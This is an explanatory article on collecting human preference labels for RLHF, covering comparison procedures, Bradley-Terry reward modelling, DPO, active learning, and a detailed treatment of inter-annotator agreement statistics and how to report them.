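# Annotator Agreement and Active Learning in Collecting Preference Data for RLHF

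## How preference labels are collected and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the models' output. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and says which is better. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to write responses that the second model scores highly. People often choose differently, so developers have to decide how far to trust the choices. The usual evidence is annotator agreement, which is how often different people make the same choice. Developers also have to decide which pairs of responses people should label, because there are too many to label them all. In active learning, an algorithm chooses the pairs.

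The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the learner did, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for it. A person could watch and supply the reward, but these learners needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score. So the researchers asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the answers, and used that function to score everything else, which meant people judged less than 1% of what the learners did.

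*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the idea to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for it to imitate. They then ranked its responses, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to give responses that the reward model scored higher.

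### One comparison from start to finish

A *preference label* records which of two candidate responses to a prompt a person prefers. The prompt and its two responses form a *comparison*, and the person who judges it is an *annotator*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many chatbots. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 answers that as of its last update it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and advises checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

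Organised labelling projects follow detailed procedures for comparing responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes those used for NVIDIA's public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a set of 17 responded to each. Good practice is to hide the models' names from annotators and to randomise the order of the responses, since people may favour whichever comes first. The human check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did both. Written guidelines define what counts as better. NVIDIA told annotators to look for readable comments in code and, in non-English tasks, to penalise responses in the wrong language. Its annotators could search the web but not use AI tools.

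Each annotator then picked a point on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked that neither response was valid. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Three to five people did this independently for every comparison.

Wang and colleagues discarded any comparison that someone had marked invalid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three labels closest to one another and rounded their average to a whole number, but discarded the comparison if those three labels were more than two points apart. Suppose four people had labelled the South African question +3, +3, +2 and −1. The −1 would be dropped, the others would average 2.67, and the dataset would record +3. Labels of +1, +1 and −1 round to 0, and the researchers published such comparisons but did not train on them. Any agreement figure for the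 finished dataset is measured after this process has removed much of the disagreement.

Projects differ in how they handle ties. The annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, had to pick a winner and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure", which is close to a tie. Christiano and colleagues allowed ties and stored each one as half a vote for each clip; if the person could not compare the clips, they dropped the pair. Ties can be common. In MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per comparison, *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 26.32% of labels as ties, after a filter on length, and ignores them in training and testing. A forced choice would have turned those ties into wins and losses, some of them probably close to random.

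InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. This uses reading time efficiently, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled the pairs and trained on them as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

Most developers train on only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, regardless of what the annotator saw. Lambert notes in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that Anthropic collected labels on an eight-point scale in its early work but reduced them to a binary signal.

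### From labels to scores

The bridge from choices to numbers is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the reward gap between them:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

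When two responses have equal rewards, the probability of preferring either one is 0.50. The probability of preferring the higher-reward response is 0.73 when the rewards differ by 1 and 0.88 when they differ by 2. Adding five to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

The model therefore predicts some disagreement even among annotators who share the same rewards. At a gap of 1, about 27 labels in every 100 favour the weaker response. The model assumes one common score for each response, so it treats disagreement between annotators who want different things as noise. It also implies that mistakes vanish as the gap grows, although people who are tired or click the wrong button still make them when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, so in their version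 the probability of choosing the better response never rises above 0.95.

A reward model is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The loss is 0.69 when the model scores the two equally, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Labels that contradict what the model has already learned therefore change it most, so a mistaken label does more damage on a clear-cut comparison than on a close one. Meta's researchers added a margin to the loss so that the gap in scores had to be wider where the annotator reported a stronger preference. On their own helpfulness test, their reward model matched the annotator 80.7% of the time when one response was "significantly better" and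 54.7% when the difference was negligible. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Without the penalty, it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It starts from the same goal, high reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution for any reward function, and, as Liu and colleagues show, one can rearrange the solution to read the reward off the best policy $\pi$, meaning the chatbot's probabilities for each response:

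$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from the other's. Substituting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that involves only the chatbot and its reference:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

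Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected response 1/148 as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 5 and −5, so the implied reward gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that people prefer the chosen response. DPO is simpler to run, but it relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption just as a reward model does.

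### Where people still do the comparing

Human comparisons make up a smaller share of training in 2026 than they did for InstructGPT. Where a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests, developers reward the model for passing the check. Elsewhere, many of the labels come from a judge model, which is a language model or reward model used in place of a person. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast from June 2026, host Nathan Lambert guessed that the leading labs still use some human preference data but that synthetic data has a much bigger role. Timbers added that the leading recipes have mostly stopped using DPO. According to Lambert, reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF on top of checkable rewards. The labs do not publish how much of that feedback comes from people.

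People are still useful for judging qualities that no rule can verify, such as the pace and plot of an engaging story, an example given by Wang and colleagues. In October 2026, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", described professionals who write grading criteria for such work, and others who rate chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. People also help keep automatic judges close to expert preferences. For the search assistant in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators do this by scoring each response separately and then comparing responses side by side. Collecting comparisons for evaluation is also a business. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert puts the annualised revenue of Arena, a site where users vote between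 two anonymous models, at about $100 million.

Human labels are not always easy to distinguish from machine labels. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by 404 Media that OpenAI employs human "AI trainers" to rate responses and that some of them had cheated by using AI. In such cases, the company pays human rates for ratings produced by a model.

### What "reliable" can mean

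Calling preference labels "reliable" can mean that different people make the same choice, that the same person would make the same choice again, or that the label captures what the developer wanted to know. Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others.

Agreement between people is the easiest kind to measure. The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same label. For InstructGPT's trained contractors, it was 72.6%. Two annotators who chose labels by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so statisticians prefer coefficients that allow for chance, such as Cohen's kappa.

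Annotators do not always agree with their own earlier labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated earlier comparisons three days later, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. With only 75 comparisons, that figure could easily be off by ten points, but it suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individuals being inconsistent. Labels of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on comparisons labeled "much better".

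Agreement cannot establish that a label measures the right thing. Annotators who all favour longer responses will agree with one another, and will probably give the same labels a week later, but the developer will learn little from their labels about which response is correct. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged responses to prompts that other people had written, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the contractors might misread what the user wanted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference at all, because people will answer a question on which they have no opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

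### Why labels are scarce, and the active learning loop

Responses cost very little to generate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends at least 50,000 prompts with four to eight responses each. With eight responses, each prompt has 28 possible pairs, so 50,000 prompts yield 1.4 million possible comparisons. The guide's rule of thumb is $2 to $5 for a comparison with three annotators, so labelling all of them would cost $2.8 million to $7 million. By the same estimate, a judge model costs about a tenth as much, and it agrees with people 85–90% of the time.

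Most of the human effort goes into reading. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. An average comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference is about 6,000 characters long, perhaps a thousand words, and at least three people must read it and justify a choice. Expertise raises the price further. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own tally from December 2026, shows platforms advertising $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches.

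Active learning tries to get more out of a limited labelling budget by choosing which comparisons to label. Developers start with a pool of unlabelled comparisons and a reward model trained on whatever labels they have. They use a selection rule, a formula that estimates how much each label would improve the model, to pick a batch. Annotators label the batch, the developers retrain the model on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats until the budget is spent. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017, choosing the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most, and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

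In RLHF, the pool of data available for labeling changes during training. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that standard active learning only involves choosing which existing data to label, whereas in RLHF the model being trained also produces the data. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. Before each round of tuning, it gathered new comparisons of the latest version's responses, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on text unlike its training data.

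When the model chooses which comparisons to label, many selection rules favor those it rates near 50:50, because under Bradley-Terry a label whose outcome is almost certain carries little information. More labels will help if the model has not yet learned which response people prefer. But for some of these comparisons, the two responses are about equally good or people want different things, and annotators will keep disagreeing however many labels the developers buy.

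## Agreement statistics and how they behave on pairwise choices

Statisticians have invented dozens of ways to correct observed agreement for the matches that guessing would produce. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Krippendorff's alpha dominates in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields. Both suit categories that have a meaning of their own, such as psychiatric diagnoses. In preference data, the categories are "response A" and "response B", and the letters are often assigned at random. Reassigning them can move a coefficient from near zero to a respectable value, even if every annotator still prefers the same responses.

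### Observed agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comparisons and have to pick a winner each time.

| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses A | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Annotator 1 chooses B | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Observed agreement, written $p_o$, is (40 + 33)/100 = 0.73. With more than two annotators, the usual method is to calculate the fraction of annotator pairs that agree on each comparison. If three people label a comparison and split 2–1, one of the three pairs agrees, so that comparison counts as one third. The overall figure is the average across comparisons.

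Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why observed agreement is hard to compare across studies. First, it depends on the number of options. Two people who choose at random agree half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. Second, some options are more common than others. If 95% of items belong to one of two categories and two people assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

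The standard remedy is to estimate the chance agreement, $p_e$, and rescale:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is the annotators' improvement over chance, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Nearly all the debate about the statistic concerns $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance.

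Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, takes $p_e$ from how often each annotator used each option. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of comparisons on which annotators 1 and 2 chose option $k$, then

$$p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

In the example, chance agreement is 0.52 × 0.55 + 0.48 × 0.45 = 0.502, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502) = 0.46. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Kilem Gwet's handbook, quotes Cohen's description of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". A kappa of 0.46 means that the annotators' agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, not that 46% of the labels are right.

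This form of kappa is defined for two particular people. In a project with dozens of annotators, "annotator 1" may just be whoever submitted first, so the separate shares don't describe any one person. An older coefficient, Scott's pi, pools the labels instead. In the example, 53.5% of all labels are A, so $p_e$ is 0.535² + 0.465² = 0.5025, and pi is also 0.46. Kappa and pi are usually this close. Pi matters because the best-known coefficients for larger groups build on it.

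### Larger groups and missing labels

Fleiss, in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended the method in 1971 to any number of annotators. Every comparison needs the same number of labels, but different people can supply them, which suits crowdwork. If each of $N$ comparisons has $m$ labels, and $n_{ik}$ of those on comparison $i$ are for option $k$, then

$$p_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{m(m-1)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2}$$

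where $\bar p_k$ is the share of all labels that went to option $k$. Suppose three annotators are unanimous on 60 comparisons out of 100 and split 2–1 on the other 40, with A and B equally common overall. Observed agreement is 0.60 + 0.40/3 = 0.73, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.47. There is a majority verdict on all 100, but that is no achievement, since three people with two options always produce one. As Artstein and Poesio point out, "Fleiss' kappa" is a misnomer, because the statistic generalises Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa.

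Many preference datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, do not have a fixed number of labels per comparison. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same comparison. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For unordered options, two labels disagree by 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The 100 comparisons in the example have 107 labels for A and 93 for B, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 107 × 93/(200 × 199) = 0.500. The annotators differed on 27 comparisons, which gives α = 1 − 0.27/0.500 = 0.46. Drawing without replacement makes alpha slightly higher than pi, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

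Alpha uses every comparison that has at least two labels and weights each by how many labels it has. Krippendorff illustrates this with four observers and 12 items. Seven of the 48 possible labels are missing, and one of the remaining 41 is the only label on its item, so the calculation uses 40 and gives an alpha of 0.743. Alpha doesn't account for why labels are missing, so if annotators skip the comparisons they find hardest, it measures agreement on the easier ones.

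Gwet's AC1 starts from a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, supposes that annotators know the answer for some items and guess on the rest, so that only the guesses can produce agreement by luck. Guesses should spread evenly over the options. If almost all the labels fall on one option, Gwet infers that few of them were guesses. With $q$ options,

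$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$$

With two options, chance agreement under Gwet's formula is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the pooled share of A. In the example it is 0.498, and AC1 is 0.46. As the labels become more lopsided, chance agreement falls towards 0 under Gwet's formula and rises towards 1 under Cohen's. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, reports that Google has used alpha to assess datasets and Meta has used Gwet's coefficient when evaluating models.

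| Statistic | Annotators | Labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | Two, or the average over pairs | Any | Skips comparisons with fewer than two labels |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Unordered | Normally uses only comparisons that both labelled |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | The same two throughout | Points on a scale | As for Cohen's kappa |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per comparison | Unordered | Original formula allows none |
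| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, number can vary | Any, given a measure of distance | Uses every comparison with two or more labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered | Original formula allows none, later versions do |

An earlier edition of *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* recommends keeping comparisons that have only one label. They cannot show agreement, but they help to estimate how common each option is. When few labels are missing, keeping these comparisons makes little difference.

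### When A nearly always wins

All the coefficients came to 0.46 in the first example because the annotators chose A about as often as B. In a second example, two annotators both choose A on 85 of 100 comparisons, both choose B on one, and disagree on 14, with each choosing A on seven of those. Observed agreement rises to 0.86. But each annotator now chooses A 92% of the time, so Cohen's chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853) = 0.05. AC1, with a chance agreement of 0.147, is 0.84.

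This is the *prevalence problem*. When one category is very common, kappa can be near zero even though raters nearly always agree. In a more extreme example from Gwet, two raters agree on 118 of 125 cases (94.4%), but Scott's pi is −0.03.

With preference data, we can check how much of this comes from which response is called A. If we toss a coin for each of the same 100 comparisons and swap the names A and B on heads, changing both annotators' labels to match, each annotator still prefers the same response as before. On average, both annotators now choose A on 43 comparisons, both choose B on 43, and they disagree on 14. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.72.

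| | First example | Lopsided example | Lopsided example after random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

So kappa on pairwise data depends on how somebody assigned the sides. The reason is simple. If one annotator chooses A half the time and the other does so with frequency $p$, chance agreement is ½$p$ + ½(1 − $p$) = ½, whatever $p$ is. Kappa then reduces to

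$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - \tfrac12}{1-\tfrac12} = 2p_o - 1$$

Gwet derives the same result and finds that pi and AC1 also behave alike in that case. With balanced sides and no ties, kappa can be calculated from a published agreement rate alone. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.45.

Whether 0.05 or 0.72 is the better description depends on what A stands for. Suppose A is always the newer of two chatbots, and annotators see the responses in random order without names. Then a kappa of 0.05 means that the annotators hardly agree about which comparisons the older chatbot won. They agreed on only one of the 15 comparisons where at least one of them preferred it. This is a problem for someone studying the newer chatbot's failures, but 0.72 is more useful for training a reward model, where the main concern is whether two people pick the same response.

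Suppose instead that A is whichever response appeared first on the screen, and both annotators saw the same order. If both chose the first response 92% of the time without reading anything, the expected counts would be 84.6, 0.6, 7.4 and 7.4, which round to the counts in the lopsided example. The kappa of 0.05 is then a warning that the annotators may not have read the responses. Swapping the names afterwards would hide this, because two annotators who read nothing would then get a kappa of about 0.71.

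The safeguard against position bias has to be in place when annotators see the responses. If the software randomises the order separately for each annotator and records which response they chose, people who always click on the first one will agree about half the time, and kappa will be about 0. If everyone saw the same order, no later calculation can fully separate a shared preference from a shared habit of choosing the first response, although a large excess of votes for the first position strongly suggests the habit.

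### Ties

A tie button gives annotators a third option, and there is no single correct way to count ties. Suppose two annotators label another 100 comparisons as follows.

| | Annotator 2: A | Annotator 2: tie | Annotator 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: A | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Annotator 1: tie | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Annotator 1: B | 5 | 6 | 30 |

The two annotators pick opposite winners on only ten comparisons. On another 24, one picks a winner and the other marks a tie. The table below applies five rules to these labels.

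| How the analyst treats a tie | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| As a third answer, which must match | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| As a coin toss between A and B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| As halfway between A and B, with squared distances | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| As grounds for dropping the comparison | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| As compatible with any answer | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The coin-toss row approximates a forced choice. Dropping the ties gives much higher figures because it leaves only the 70 comparisons on which both people saw a clear winner. Those figures are accurate for that subset, but it is easier than the full data the developer collected. Krippendorff's alpha is close to kappa under each rule that treats the labels alike. AC1 is 0.50 when a tie counts as a third answer.

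Real labels show a similar spread. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, with two students per comparison and "no preference" as an option. The students gave identical answers 59% of the time. Counting "no preference" as agreeing with any answer raised the figure to 81%. A paper could correctly report either figure as the dataset's agreement rate.

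A tie button can affect the result even if nobody presses it. If an unused tie option were added to the first example, with its 73 matching choices, Cohen's kappa and alpha would stay at 0.46, because an option that nobody chooses adds nothing to chance agreement. AC1 would rise to 0.64, because its formula includes the number of options. An old objection to a simpler coefficient, which sets chance agreement to one divided by the number of options, is that unused options raise it too. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* replies that adding dummy categories to raise a score is malpractice, and that no statistic should have to guard against it. But a developer may offer a tie button in good faith and find that the annotators ignore it.

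### Strength scales

When annotators also rate how much better the winner is, treating each point on the scale as a separate category makes agreement look poor, since "slightly better" and "much better" then count as a complete mismatch. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit. It compares the average observed penalty with the average penalty expected by chance:

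$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons on which annotator 1 chose point $i$ and annotator 2 chose point $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if they chose independently, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. Quadratic-weighted kappa sets $w_{ij}$ to the squared distance between the points, $(i-j)^2$.

Two hypothetical datasets each contain 100 comparisons, rated by two annotators on a scale of −2, −1, +1 and +2, where the sign shows which response the annotator prefers and the size shows how strongly. In both datasets, each annotator uses each point 25 times. The annotators choose the same point on 60 comparisons, favour the same response but differ by one point in strength on 20, and favour opposite responses on the other 20. Those last 20 are all +1 against −1 in the first dataset and all +2 against −2 in the second.

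| | Mild reversals | Strong reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the winner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa on the winner | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the exact point | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Kappa on the exact point | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Weighted kappa distinguishes the two datasets, but plain kappa does not. The distinction matters because mild reversals are expected in close comparisons, while strong ones suggest that people want different things or that somebody misread the scale. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances gives almost the same values as weighted kappa and can handle more than two annotators. Gwet's AC1, like plain kappa, is 0.47 in both datasets, but its weighted version, AC2, distinguishes them.

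The squared distance was not designed for preferences, though. On a scale from −3 to +3, annotators who answer +1 and +3 favour the same response, while those who answer +1 and −1 favour opposite ones. Both pairs are two points apart, so both incur a penalty of 4. A developer who will train only on which response annotators preferred, not how strongly, cares only about the second disagreement.

The penalty also depends on how the analyst numbers the points. If the six points of HelpSteer3-Preference's scale are numbered from 1 to 6, +1 and −1 become neighbours with a penalty of 1, so this reversal is penalised less than a two-point difference in strength. In the dataset with mild reversals, numbering the points from 1 to 4 raises weighted kappa from 0.80 to 0.84. Krippendorff's example with four observers shows the same sensitivity: alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered names,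 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers. Reporting agreement on the winner alongside any weighted figure gives readers a figure they can compare.

### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Papers often label kappa values, calling 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Its example was a study in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch chose the labels to describe levels of kappa consistently when discussing these data. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no derivation.

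Other sources use different cutoffs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents the 1977 scale alongside a later adaptation that labels 0.61 to 0.80 only "good", and warns that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as the accepted threshold in computational linguistics.

These thresholds are arbitrary for subjective choices, because kappa depends heavily on how close the two responses are in quality. At a reward gap of 2, two annotators with identical tastes who behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would each pick the better response 88% of the time and agree on 79% of comparisons. If the better response appears equally often on each side, kappa is 0.58, just short of "substantial". At a gap of 1, they agree on 61% and kappa is 0.21. Training and clearer guidelines would not help. A developer could reach "almost perfect" agreement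 by collecting only comparisons with an obvious winner, but a reward model would learn very little from them.

The labels also don't transfer well between coefficients. In the lopsided example, agreement on the same judgements is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, but "substantial" by either after the random swaps. It is more useful to ask whether agreement is high enough for a particular purpose, such as detecting a five-point difference in win rate between two chatbots, and no general scale can show that.

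### Is it right to correct for chance?

Gwet objects to kappa mainly because it treats every label as a possible guess. Most annotators read the responses and have some reason for their choice, so the chance agreement that Cohen's formula subtracts may not have occurred. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* adds that multiplying the shares of labels two annotators give to a category yields a probability of agreement only if their labels are independent, which is not true of competent annotators.

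The best reply is that $p_e$ is a baseline and does not have to describe anyone's behaviour. One could estimate it by randomly pairing annotator 1's label on each comparison with annotator 2's label on a different one and counting how many pairs agree. In the first example, about half the pairs would agree. This is the agreement that the annotators' overall label frequencies would produce if the content played no part, and it is worth knowing even if nobody guessed.

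The same criticism applies more strongly to AC1, which does assume a model of how annotators behave. Gwet tested it in a simulation where 95% of items belonged to one category and each annotator guessed 5% of the time. With 100 items, kappa came out about 35% below the true value and AC1 less than 1% below. But the simulated annotators fit AC1's assumption that people either know the correct category or toss a fair coin. Where preferences are a matter of taste, there may be no correct category, and a careless annotator may favour one side. The two people who choose the first response 92% of the time without reading would have an expected AC1 of 0.83, compared with 0.84 in the lopsided example, where the annotators might be diligent. AC1 cannot distinguish these cases, so it is a poor check on annotators who share a habit.

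Critics also complain that Cohen's kappa is higher when annotators have different leanings, even if they agree equally often. If two people agree on 73% of comparisons and each chooses A half the time, kappa is 0.46. If one chooses A 60% of the time and the other 40%, with the same 73% agreement, kappa is 0.48. Artstein and Poesio think this is less paradoxical than it sounds, because different leanings also tend to lower the observed agreement. They think the choice of coefficient should depend on what one means by chance. Cohen's kappa defines chance agreement for the two people who produced the labels, while the pooled coefficients define it for any two people who might have produced them. RLHF developers usually expect to hire more annotators from the same pool, which favours Fleiss' kappa or alpha.

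For forced choices with balanced sides, the dispute has little practical importance. Kappa is then $2p_o - 1$, so it ranks datasets in the same order as observed agreement, which is easier to understand and would be enough by itself. Correction becomes useful when datasets offer annotators different options, for instance when one allows ties and another has a seven-point scale. Even then it removes only part of the difference, as the five tie rules show.

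A more basic objection to all of these statistics is that some disagreement is valid. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, by Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, makes this argument, rejecting the conventional view that measurement is valid only if annotators agree, because that view assumes each text has one correct classification. If they are right, a low kappa for preference labels may be an accurate finding about the people or the prompts, and a developer who keeps rewriting the guidelines until kappa rises could be removing information.

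### What a dataset report should state

A kappa for pairwise data is almost impossible to interpret on its own. Readers also need to know which kappa it is (Cohen's, Fleiss' or a weighted version), the observed agreement, and the number of labels per comparison. If annotators could choose a tie, readers need the rule for counting ties and the share of labels that were ties. If annotators rated how strongly they preferred a response, readers need the weights and the agreement on the winner alone. Readers also need to know what A and B stood for, how often each won, and whether the order of the responses was randomised separately for each annotator.

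Sampling error is larger than people tend to assume. For a forced choice with balanced sides, the standard error of kappa is approximately

$$2\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. In the first example that is 0.09, so the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.28 to 0.63, which covers three of Landis and Koch's verbal grades. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 1,200 comparisons with two labels each.

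When the sides are unbalanced, the appropriate formulas are the general ones in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969), which corrected earlier formulas that mostly overstated the standard error. For the lopsided example, they give an interval from about −0.19 to 0.28. Gwet warns that the variance Fleiss published in 1971 for larger groups of annotators holds only if there is no agreement beyond chance, so it is unsuitable for confidence intervals.

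All these formulas treat comparisons as independent. When many comparisons come from the same prompt, as with InstructGPT's rankings, resampling whole prompts is a safer way to estimate how much the coefficient varies. Gwet's variances also treat the annotators as fixed, so the resulting intervals do not include the variation that would come from using different annotators.

Finally, a report should say whether anyone filtered the labels before measuring agreement, because removing disagreements raises all of these statistics. When Dsouza and Kovatchev excluded the comparisons on which their annotators were at least three points apart, about 13% of the total, kappa on the preferred response rose from 0.40 to 0.64. The original release of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 also left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to obtain the individual labels to study them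 in *Diverging Preferences*. Agreement is worth publishing both before and after filtering, since the first figure describes the annotators and the second describes the training data.

Most of this fits in a few lines. For the first example, a report could read: "Two annotators from a pool of 30 independently labelled each of 100 comparisons. We did not allow ties, and we randomised the order of responses separately for each annotator. The two annotators chose the same response in 73% of comparisons (95% interval 64–82%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.46 (0.28–0.63). Response A, from the newer model, received 53.5% of the votes. We removed no comparisons before calculating these figures."

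## Agreement rates in real datasets and what they imply about label errors

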